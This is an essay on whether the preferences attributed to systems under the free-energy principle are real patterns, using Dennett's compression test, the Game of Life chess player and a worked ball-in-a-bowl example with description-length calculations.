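# Free-energy preferences as real patterns: between literal wanting and useful fiction

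## What the free-energy principle calls a preference

According to the free-energy principle, a modeller can describe a system that keeps its form over time as minimising the surprisal of its sensory states, where surprisal measures how improbable a state is under a model. Such systems include cells, brains and, on a wide reading, almost any stable physical thing. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle as a theory of the brain, and he and his colleagues have since applied it far more generally.

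Active inference is the modelling framework that goes with the free-energy principle. In an active inference model, a system adjusts its estimates of the world to fit what it senses, and it also acts to bring about the observations that its model expects or prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists many simulations that use such models, including simulations of reading, navigation, addiction and hallucination.

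These models have no separate quantity for wanting. They represent what an ordinary speaker would call a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the more likely the distribution makes an outcome, the more the system counts as preferring it. This is an odd use of probability, since a patient may expect bad news without wanting it, and most people who buy lottery tickets want a prize they do not expect to win. Explaining how a probability could serve as a goal takes a little mathematics.

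### Surprisal and free energy

The surprisal of an observation $o$ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$-\ln P(o)$$

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. An observation with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has 2.3. The number depends only on the model that supplies the probability, whether or not anyone feels surprised. The free-energy literature often takes that model to describe what is typical of the system. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) gives the example of a fish out of water, which is in a surprising state because being there is not typical of fish.

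A generative model is a probability distribution over observations together with the hidden states that cause them. It splits into a likelihood (how probable each observation is, given a hidden state) and a prior (how probable each hidden state is to begin with):

$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose the hidden state is whether food is near, with a prior probability of 0.5, and a certain smell occurs with probability 0.8 when food is near and 0.2 when it is not. These probabilities define a complete, though tiny, generative model. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston uses "model" only for a distribution of this kind. "Belief" in this literature likewise means a probability distribution, without implying that anyone holds an opinion.

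Given the smell, Bayes' rule puts the probability that food is near at 0.8. In a realistic model the same calculation would mean summing over every combination of hidden causes, which is usually out of reach. So the modeller works with an approximate belief $Q(s)$ and a score for how good it is. The score is the variational free energy:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

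The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ under $Q$, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide and never negative. Free energy therefore cannot fall below surprisal, which makes it an upper bound on surprisal. In the earlier example, the smell has an overall probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.69 nats. A system that left its belief at 0.5 after the smell would have a free energy of 0.92 nats. Moving the belief to 0.8 lowers the free energy to its minimum of 0.69 nats.

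Better beliefs cannot lower it, because the smell has already happened. But a system can still change its next observation by acting.

### A goal written as a probability

A modeller specifies an active inference agent with several arrays. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which applies the framework to people's use of data visualisations, lists the usual ones: starting probabilities for the hidden states, the likelihood of each observation in each state, the transitions between states under each action, and preferences over future outcomes. The preferences, conventionally labelled C, form a distribution $P(o \mid C)$, called the prior preference, which gives a high probability to the outcomes that function as goals.

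Da Costa and colleagues describe this as building an optimism bias into the model. For them, a preference is just "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". *Hierarchical Active Inference* expresses the same idea in terms of motivation. It equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so a separate scale of value is unnecessary.

The agent then compares policies, meaning sequences of actions, by their expected free energy. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

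$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

The divergence, or risk, is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes it prefers. The other term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A policy that leads to states with unreliable signals is therefore penalized, whatever else it offers. The sum of risk and ambiguity can also be split into a part for information and a part for preferred outcomes. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* applies this split to a taster deciding whether to swirl the glass and sniff again. She weighs how much the extra sniff would teach her about the wine against how likely it is to bring the aromas she prefers.

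Policies with low expected free energy become probable. The usual rule is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the policy precision, which sets how strictly choice follows the scores.

Now take a model of a foraging animal in which the prior preference gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. Policy A yields food with probability 0.8, policy B with probability 0.3. The divergences are

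$$\text{A:}\quad 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

If the two policies are equally ambiguous, the ambiguity terms cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, the probability of A is then $1/(1+e^{-0.99})$, or about 73%. The modelled animal therefore usually goes where the food is, even though the calculation has no term for hunger.

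Suppose another policy, just as ambiguous as A and B, guaranteed food. Its divergence from the preference is $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11 nats, so it scores slightly worse than A, even though A fails to provide food a fifth of the time. This happens because a prior preference is a target to match, and a guaranteed meal overshoots a target of 0.9. An agent that maximised expected utility and valued food above no food would take the guaranteed meal every time. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) rightly presents utilities and desired distributions as alternative ways to express a goal, but they do not always lead to the same choice. How much they differ depends on how sharply peaked the preference is.

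### Precision, and why some read it as caring

Precision is the general name for that sharpness. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* describes it as the inverse of variability or uncertainty. At high precision, the probability of the most likely option in a distribution approaches 1. At low precision, according to *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation* (2022), the options tend towards equal probability.

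A convenient measure of the preference itself is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A preference of 0.9 to 0.1 has log-odds of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and a sharper preference of 0.99 to 0.01 has log-odds of $\ln 99$, about 4.6. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* obtains preferences by passing the objective returns of outcomes through a softmax with a sensitivity parameter. If food returns 1 and no food returns 0, a sensitivity of 2.2 produces the milder preference and a sensitivity of 4.6 produces the sharper one, although the returns are the same in both cases.

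| Preference (food / no food) | Policy precision | Divergence of A | Divergence of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 73% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 90% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 88% |

Making the preference more precise also removes the oddity about the sure meal, which now has a divergence of 0.01, compared with 0.43 for A. The more precise a preference is, the more matching a target looks like maximising.

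The last row of the table shows why it is hard to infer the strength of a preference from behaviour. The preference there is the mild one, but the policy precision has doubled, and the modelled animal chooses A almost as often as it does with the sharp preference. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes policy precision as the agent's confidence in its beliefs about policies, which is different from how much it prefers food. From this one choice, an observer could not tell whether the animal had a strong preference or high confidence. Distinguishing the two would take further choices with other odds.

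Still, some people understandably treat precision as a measure of how much a system cares, because it behaves as one would expect strength of desire to behave. The more weight food has, the more reliably the system pursues it and the more of other good things it will give up to get it. The idea also answers the complaint that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire, while everyday psychology explains action by belief and desire together. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) took up this complaint in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, and Krupnik (2025) reviews the replies in *Born to act*. In one, the agent's confidence that an action will lead to its preferred state plays the part of desire, and a simulated agent shows how a precision parameter can stand for the desire's strength. In another, affect regulates precision, and because affect registers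 the condition of the body, precision is tied to what the body needs. Several researchers have also linked policy precision to dopamine as a proposed biological counterpart. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Beyond desire?*, goes further and treats desires themselves as webs of prior "beliefs".

None of this shows that precision and caring are the same thing. Krupnik cites the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that predicting a state, even with great confidence, does not explain why a system would act to make the prediction true when it could revise the prediction instead. The standard answer is that some predictions are innate and resist revision. That seems right as a description of how the models work, but it explains only why a preference persists, not whether the outcome matters to anyone. Krupnik reserves the word "desire" for deliberate, conscious, emotionally loaded choice and points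 out that habitual behavior reaches its goals without it, so a habit can strongly influence what a person does next while involving very little feeling.

Precision can mislead even as a measure of bare striving. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained simulated agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, over 200 episodes of five steps each. Some agents had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on a single tile, while others had "soft" ones, which spread the probability over tiles according to their distance from the goal. They describe this difference as setting how strongly the agent wants to get there. When the agents also had a schedule of intermediate goals, those with hard preferences did clearly better. All ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards, while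 the soft-preference agents kept lapsing. Without the schedule, the soft-preference agents were at the goal slightly more of the time, 15% against 14.2%.

With ten agents of each kind, the gap is too small to rely on, but the mechanism behind it is more informative. A sharply peaked preference is very far from a confident prediction of ending up somewhere else, and less far from a vague prediction. The agents therefore overrated policies they had hardly tried and whose results they could not yet predict. Spreading the preference out limited this error. Having a more concentrated distribution therefore corresponds only loosely, at best, to wanting something more.

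### The intentional stance

People explained behaviour by beliefs and desires long before generative models existed, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known analysis of the practice. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, for example to predict that a branch will break when the snow comes. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will function as designed, and so can predict that a match will light when struck without knowing any chemistry. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with certain information and goals, works out what it would be sensible to do given both, and predicts that it will do that.

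His example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing about its brain or any training it has had. They only need to assume that it sees the cat and the cheese, wants to eat, and wants to avoid being eaten.

Dennett's definition covers systems whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not they really have any. He thought doubts about whether a chess computer truly wants to win were misplaced, since calling its desires "goal-specifications" would not change the prediction. He considered the choice of stance a practical matter and thought one could change stance at will.

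An active inference model is close to a quantitative intentional-stance prediction. The likelihoods and transitions stand in for the mouse's beliefs, the prior preference for its desires, and the softmax over expected free energy for its rationality. The match is imperfect, though. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of goal and belief ascription, uses only a system's outward behaviour and considers every possible assignment of beliefs to it. Work on the free-energy principle also covers internal states, and it tends to look for a single privileged assignment that relates the system to its actual environment. That project is more ambitious than Dennett's of 1971, which makes the question of whether the system really has the ascribed states harder to dismiss.

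### Literal, useful or empty

What counts as a preference under the free-energy principle depends partly on where the preference distribution comes from. In most simulations, a person specifies it. Van Oostrum and colleagues treat it as given to the agent and distinct from the generative model, and Torresan and colleagues compare choosing it to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by numerical reward. But the free-energy principle also allows a modeller to derive preferences from a system's typical behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues identify an agent's preferences with its steady-state density, the distribution of states to which the system returns after a disturbance. On that definition, anything that settles into a characteristic range of states prefers those states.

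Defenders of the principle accept much of this. Ramstead and colleagues write that every physical thing looks as if it were performing inference, and that the mathematics formalises the truism that, on average, systems do what they do on average. They regard this generality as a strength. A critic may answer that if every stable system automatically has a preference, ascribing one is uninformative.

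So a preference in this technical sense might be literal, something the system really has and acts on. It might be instrumental, a modelling device used for convenience, without any claim about the system. Or it might be trivially universal, true of everything and therefore uninformative. Friston's phrase "as if" does not fit neatly into any of these categories. He uses it to mark a mathematical equivalence, which he allows can be interpreted in more than one way.

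Dennett's later work suggests a position in between, on which some of these preferences are real patterns. On this view, a preference is real when mentioning it gives a shorter description of what the system does than any description that leaves it out. The mouse's preference can therefore be real even if no component inside the mouse stores the number 0.9. Having a preference distribution isn't enough, since almost every stable system has one, and whether mentioning the preference shortens the description will vary from system to system.

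Even if the preference is real, we can't infer from precision whether anything matters to the system. The 73% in the food example is the same whether the model describes a starving vole or a few lines of code that print the word "food". A programmer could make the program pursue food more reliably by editing one number to raise the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.6. According to some theories of caring, the decisive difference is that the vole dies if it keeps choosing B, whereas the program keeps running as before.

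## Dot patterns and a chess player in the Game of Life: when a pattern is real

In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question of whether a chess computer really wants to win. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) takes up the same question about beliefs, and its answer carries over to desires. It compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no matter of its own, yet physicists get the right answers by calculating with it. Dennett contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. If abstract objects exist at all, both points exist, but the centre of gravity has a better claim to be called real because it helps people describe actual forces.

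Preference distributions raise the same problem. Some may be like centres of gravity and others like the sock centre, so a way to tell them apart would be useful.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett begins with six printed rectangles, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, to make five black squares with white gaps between them. It also added a different amount of random noise to each frame. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) gives the range as 1% to 50%. The squares are obvious at 1% but have disappeared completely at 50%, so readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced that frame.

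Suppose someone has to send a frame exactly as printed. She can always send the bit map, a 900-bit list of each dot's colour. Or she can describe the squares and add a list of exceptions. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description much shorter than the series will reproduce it. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If the sender printed the same 900 bits as hexadecimal digits, most readers would see no pattern, but it would still be there.

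Dennett does not work out how much shorter the descriptions are, so the figures below are an addition to his paper. If each dot has an independent probability $p$ of being an exception, the best code for the exceptions needs on average $900\,H(p)$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Noise rate | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before stating the squares |
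|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The sender must also state the rule for the squares. If that takes 40 bits, the frame with 33% noise still contains the pattern, because its description is 37 bits shorter than the bit map. Describing the frame with 50% noise this way would take 940 bits, which is longer than the bit map.

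The choice of code matters more than Dennett's presentation suggests. He imagines listing the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88"), and each number up to 900 takes ten bits. Nine exceptions take 90 bits, far fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot. But at 10% noise there are ninety exceptions, and the list alone takes 900 bits, even though the squares are still easy to see. Failing to compress the image therefore doesn't prove that it has no pattern, because the code may be poor.

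In a footnote, Dennett rules out shortening the message by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. A general system would need a name for every possible 900-dot frame, and those names would be 900 bits long. Similarly, a modeller can always invent a preference for exactly what a system did, step by step, but stating that preference would take as long as listing the steps.

A pattern can also pass the test to a greater or lesser degree. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six images with increasing amounts of noise. Each took up 65 KB uncompressed. The cleanest shrank to 1 KB, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest did not shrink at all.

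Such a frame can also be made without printing clean squares and then adding noise. Dennett made another set by scattering black dots around five centres. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges emerged, although no step involved a clean square. So, as Brons argues, the pattern in Dennett's analogy is an idealisation and need not have existed before the noise.

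### Counting the bits

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, puts this accounting into a standard form. Chaitin's measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, and no general procedure can compute it. In practice a modeller settles on a class of models and a code, and looks for the model with the smallest total description length:

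$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to state the data once the model is known. Gładziejewski's example is the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times is a 2-bit model that gets ten bits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice is an 8-bit model that gets two bits wrong, for a total of 10. Writing the string out takes 16 bits, so the 8-bit model has the lowest total of the three.

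Gładziejewski omits a better model from his list. The string is exactly "01101110" twice, and describing it that way takes 8 bits and makes no mistakes. The best candidate anyone has thought of may not be the best there is, so any claim that a preference gives the shortest description of some behaviour could be wrong for the same reason. For simplicity, he also counts only one bit per mistake, but the receiver would need to know where each mistake is, and picking out one position in sixteen takes four bits. With that correction, his best model takes 16 bits, the same as writing the string out, so a small saving on a short record may come entirely from how someone counts the bits.

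For a model that gives probabilities, $L(D \mid M)$ is the surprisal of the data in bits, because an ideal code uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for an outcome with probability $P$. The foraging animal described earlier chose policy A 73% of the time. Listing 100 of its choices takes 100 bits, or about 84 with a model that correctly predicts the 73%. Stating the preference, the precision and the predicted results of each policy probably takes more than the 16 bits saved. Over 10,000 choices the model saves nearly 1,600 bits, which is probably more than it takes to state. However, the bare statement "it chooses A 73% of the time" saves just as much, so the preference model has to give a shorter total description than rival models as well as the list.

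### A chess player made of cells

Dennett extends his argument from dot patterns to minds using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. The game has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next tick. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and any other cell will be off.

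A row of three on-cells turns into a column at the next tick and back into a row at the tick after that. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on.

A glider is a configuration of five cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. To find out where it will be after 400 ticks, someone could apply the rule 400 times to the glider and its immediate surroundings, about 25 cells, which takes 10,000 small calculations. Someone who knows about gliders can predict that it will be 100 cells to the south-east. She saves almost all the work but takes a small risk, because stray cells might collide with the glider and break it up. The cell-by-cell method never goes wrong, but it doesn't describe anything as moving, since cells stay where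 they are and only switch on and off.

With enough gliders and other parts, one can build a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across. A universal Turing machine can run a chess program, and Dennett imagines one playing against itself.

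An observer could still predict the chess player cell by cell. She could also take the design stance, treating it as a computer and following its symbols and machine states. This saves her from tracking the cells, but it relies on the machine continuing to work. Or she could take the intentional stance, work out white's best move, and use her knowledge of how the machine encodes moves to predict the next stream of gliders. A chess player can do this in her head, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. But this adds the risk that the program may not play the best move, and debris can still wreck the machine halfway through a game.

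Dennett thinks this way of predicting saves just as much effort in ordinary life. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at him, though not by tracing the light to his eyes and the signals to his muscles.

Dennett says in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which allows a rough estimate of the saving in chess. If there are thirty legal moves, three remain. Picking out one move from thirty takes 4.9 bits and picking out one from three takes 1.6, so the stance saves about 3.3 bits a move whenever the actual move is among the three. Forty such moves would save about 130 bits, minus the bits needed to state what counts as good chess.

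In the Game of Life, however, a method of prediction can save effort without saving bits. The starting configuration and the rule determine every later state of every cell, so together they describe the whole game exactly. This description is far shorter than a tick-by-tick record and includes nothing about chess. The intentional stance therefore mostly saves calculation here. Dennett's word "efficient" covers both kinds of saving. The difference matters less in practice with animals and people, because nobody has a complete description of their starting state, and an observer must rely on a record of what they did.

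### Mild realism and its neighbours

Dennett places his view among five positions on the reality of beliefs. Jerry Fodor's position, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism", is the closest of the five to the literal reading. Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, and that the pattern in behaviour is the blurred effect of a much cleaner pattern inside. Someone who took this view of a hungry vole would look for a part of its brain that encodes the preference for food.

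Dennett's main reply is that behaviour can be orderly without copying its order from something else. Natural selection and learning favour good design, and a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics although those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird. Some readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no effects. He answers with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". Knowing whether passers-by will understand the sign helps far more in predicting how many people it will draw, in New York or Tokyo, than knowing its colour or lettering. Changing what people believe changes what they do, and he counts that as a causal power of beliefs.

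Donald Davidson was also a realist, but he did not posit inner sentences. He thought two different interpretations of a person could both be right, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature. Dennett's mild realism also finds the pattern in behaviour, but he allows that two interpretations may really conflict. The philosopher John Haugeland, who later criticised Dennett's account of patterns, pointed out that this difference makes Davidson the stronger realist.

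Richard Rorty, on the other side, holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett compares the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on those. Paul Churchland agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour remarkably well but expected neuroscience to replace it with something better. Dennett grants that a description of the brain would in principle predict more, but if that description is hardly shorter than the bit map, few people will give up talk of beliefs for it.

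Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, and thinks the view is clearer than either label. That is a little evasive, but his test does separate him from Fodor, since a preference can pass it without any matching part inside the system, and from Rorty, since one can fail it no matter how many people find the preference natural to ascribe.

### Two observers, two patterns

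Two imaginary observers, Jones and Brown, illustrate the disagreement with Davidson. In one story they bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bases his bets on the plain pattern of black squares and accepts the noise level of the 33% frame. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his pattern is complicated and slow to use. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich because he can place more bets.

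Dennett treats this as a trade-off and says that both patterns are real. Description length gives a more definite comparison. Over 900 dots, Jones's exceptions take 823 bits to list and Brown's take 258, so Brown's total description is shorter as long as his rule takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Jones's description is still shorter than the bit map, which is all Dennett requires for a pattern to be real.

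In the other story, Jones and Brown interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella by ascribing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. They usually make the same predictions, but once Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if Brown is right, Dennett thinks this need not show that Brown's interpretation was better. Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster. If each is right in some of their disagreements, and neither can use the results to improve his interpretation, there may be no further fact about which one describes what Ella really believed.

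A close look at Ella just before the event would have favoured Brown. Dennett accepts this, but says that an observer who goes into such detail has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He also doesn't think that every interpretation is acceptable. If someone can save an interpretation only by supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, he should give it up.

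If Dennett is right, it may be a mistake to talk about "the" preference of a system. One model of the vole might give food a probability of 0.9, and another might use a different distribution and different beliefs. Both could shorten the record by the same amount while disagreeing about particular choices. Then both preferences would be real patterns, and there would be no fact about which one the vole had. This problem goes further than the earlier difficulty of telling a strong preference from high policy precision, because more choices could settle that one.

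Still, lasting ties of this kind are probably rarer than the story of Ella suggests. A tie lasts only if the two models predict equally well on average for as long as anyone keeps watching. If one model saves just a hundredth of a bit more per choice, it will be 100 bits ahead after 10,000 choices. I expect agreement on the main point and disagreement on the details to be more common.

For instance, every good model of the vole might include a preference for food over no food, while only one includes the figure of 0.9.

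### How much interpretation a pattern may need

Tyler Millhouse, who made the compressed images, broadly agrees with Dennett. In an interview in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he presents real patterns as an alternative to the view that all scientific models are useful fictions. But he has published two criticisms of the compression test.

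Dennett justifies a simple high-level model by treating it as a compressed version of the fine-grained behaviour beneath it. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work undermines this justification. The chess player shows why one might doubt the comparison with compression. A receiver can expand a compressed file to get the original back, but nobody can expand "white takes the rook" into the states of $10^{13}$ cells. The sentence is short because it leaves out nearly everything about them.

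A defender can reply that the chess description only has to account for the moves. Dennett allows for this when he says that people often want an inexact copy that keeps the pattern they care about. Likewise, attributing a preference for food to the vole has to shorten the record of its choices, but can ignore its individual neurons. The reply seems right, but whether the pattern counts as real then depends heavily on how someone turns physical events into a record of moves or choices.

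An interpreter with a sufficiently contrived scheme can read even a warm brick as playing chess. The interpreter lets the brick's state at noon stand for the first move of a famous game, its state a second later for the next move, and so on. The resulting record is full of excellent chess, and the intentional stance compresses it well.

Millhouse's other paper, *Really Real Patterns* (2021), deals with such cases by treating a pattern as less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was working at the time, illustrates the problem with a study meant to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective.

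According to the passages that Geometry Matters reproduces, an interpretation tends to be simpler when the physical states it groups together resemble one another and differ from the rest. The brick scheme has no such grouping, and a program to compute it would have to contain the whole game. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, an earlier work by Millhouse, also requires the physical system to have a counterpart to what the abstract machine would have done given a different input. The brick scheme fails this condition because the brick would have done nothing different if its opponent had chosen another opening.

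This is a sensible addition to Dennett's test, and it matters for the free-energy principle because a modeller decides which physical variables count as observations and which as actions. One way to adopt it is to add the length of the interpretation to the description length. For the vole this adds little length, because "food" can mean the same thing in every trial. If a modeller had to redefine "food" for each trial, the extra definitions would cancel out whatever length the preference had saved. Program length depends somewhat on the programming language, so close cases will remain hard to decide.

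McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any dataset can be described as the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on that remainder, and therefore on causes unrelated to the pattern. If those causes change, a bogus pattern may compress the new data better than the real one. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

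McAllister is right that compression depends on the noise, but Dennett has already accepted this. The same program produced all six frames, and Dennett denies that there is a pattern in the noisiest. McAllister wants patterns to reveal the separate causes at work in the world, whereas Dennett's test concerns what is in a given body of data. Most candidates fail that test. Under any fixed code, fewer than one in 500 of all possible 900-dot frames can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. The dependence on noise does mean that a preference may be a real pattern in one record of an animal's behaviour and absent from another.

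Other defenders rely less on counting bits. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, says that the bare definition should not settle by itself which patterns are substantive, so critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of it. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, judges whether a pattern is real by how much the theories that include it explain and how reliably they predict. Fluids qualify because physicists could not in practice study large-scale flow atom by atom. Wallace's criterion also helps with Millhouse's point about data science, because a theory of fluids can be indispensable even though nobody can recover the positions of the atoms from it.

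But Wallace himself asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who uses a pattern without calling it real does exactly the same science. He observes that if "real" only means "useful to talk about", the view moves back towards instrumentalism. For preferences, that is a good reason to keep counting bits where possible. Two people may find different descriptions of a vole useful, but once they agree on the record, the interpretation and the code, they can check which description is shorter.

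## A ball in a bowl: how every stable system can be given a preference

A ball sits in a bowl of thick oil on a shaking table. It keeps rolling back towards the bottom and the shaking keeps knocking it away, so it spends more time near the bottom than near the rim. Da Costa and colleagues identify a system's preferences with the distribution of states to which it returns. By that definition the ball has a preference, though hardly anyone would say that it wants to be near the bottom. The ball is simple enough for a modeller to work out its preference exactly and count the bits that the preference saves.

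### From a bowl to a preference

Let $x$ be the ball's distance from the bottom, measured along a single line. Thick oil stops the ball from building up momentum, so the slope under it sets its speed:

$$dx = -kx\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW$$

Here $k$ measures how strongly the bowl returns the ball to the bottom, $D$ measures how hard the table shakes, and $dW$ is a random push with mean zero and variance $dt$.

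Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of finding the ball at $x$. The slope moves probability inwards at a rate $kx\,p$, and the shaking spreads it outwards at a rate $-D\,dp/dx$. The density stops changing when these two flows cancel. Setting them equal and dividing by $D\,p$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln p(x) = -\frac{kx}{D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(x) \propto e^{-kx^2/2D}$$

This is a normal distribution centred on the bottom, with variance $D/k$. If $k$ is 1 per second and $D$ is 1 square centimetre per second, its standard deviation is 1 centimetre.

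A modeller can now call $p(x)$ a prior preference. The ball "prefers" the bottom to a point 2 centimetres away by 2 nats, meaning the density at the bottom is about 7.4 times the density there. The precision of the preference is $k/D$, so doubling the strength of the bowl's pull or halving $D$ doubles it. Steadying the table enough to halve $D$ makes the ball prefer the bottom twice as strongly, although the ball and the bowl have not changed.

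The modeller can restate the ball's motion in the same terms. Rearranging the last equation gives

$$-kx = D\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln p(x)$$

Apart from the random pushes, the ball always moves towards states it prefers more. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general equation that the principle assumes, and the ball's motion is the one-dimensional case.

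Defenders of the principle do talk this way. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) allow a system's most likely paths to be read as its "preferred trajectories". The ball's most likely path from any starting point is a smooth roll to the bottom, which is the path it would take without any pushes.

### The advantage over the best rival

Suppose one observer describes the ball by the pull of the bowl, $k$, and the strength of the shaking, $D$. Another describes it by the precision of its preference, $k/D$, and the rate at which the ball moves up the log of that preference, also $D$. Each can get the other's numbers by one multiplication or division. Both predict that, $\tau$ seconds after the ball was at $x$, its position will have mean $xe^{-k\tau}$ and variance $(D/k)(1-e^{-2k\tau})$. They give every possible record the same probability,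 so they need the same number of bits to encode each record.

The quantity to check is the preference's advantage over the best rival:

$$A = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Here $L_{\text{with}}$ is the total length of the shortest description that uses preferences, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the total length of the shortest one that does not. For the ball, $A$ is zero because "preference" is just another name for the shape of the bowl, rescaled by the shaking.

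The ball's preference still easily beats a bare list. Suppose the bowl is 20 centimetres wide and someone records the ball's position once a second, to the nearest millimetre, for 1,000 seconds. There are 200 possible positions, so a plain list needs about 7.6 bits for each reading. Either model needs about 5.3. Allowing 40 bits to state the two parameters, the totals are:

| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the readings | Total |
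|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0 | 7,644 | 7,644 |
| Bowl and shaking | 40 | 5,264 | 5,304 |
| Preference for the bottom | 40 | 5,264 | 5,304 |

The ball's preference therefore passes Dennett's stated test. So does the preference of nearly anything else that settles down, including a pendulum, an example the philosopher Kathryn Nave has used in a similar argument. If the middle position relied on this test alone, it would be trivial, because it would apply to nearly every stable system. It needs the stronger requirement that $A$ be greater than zero.

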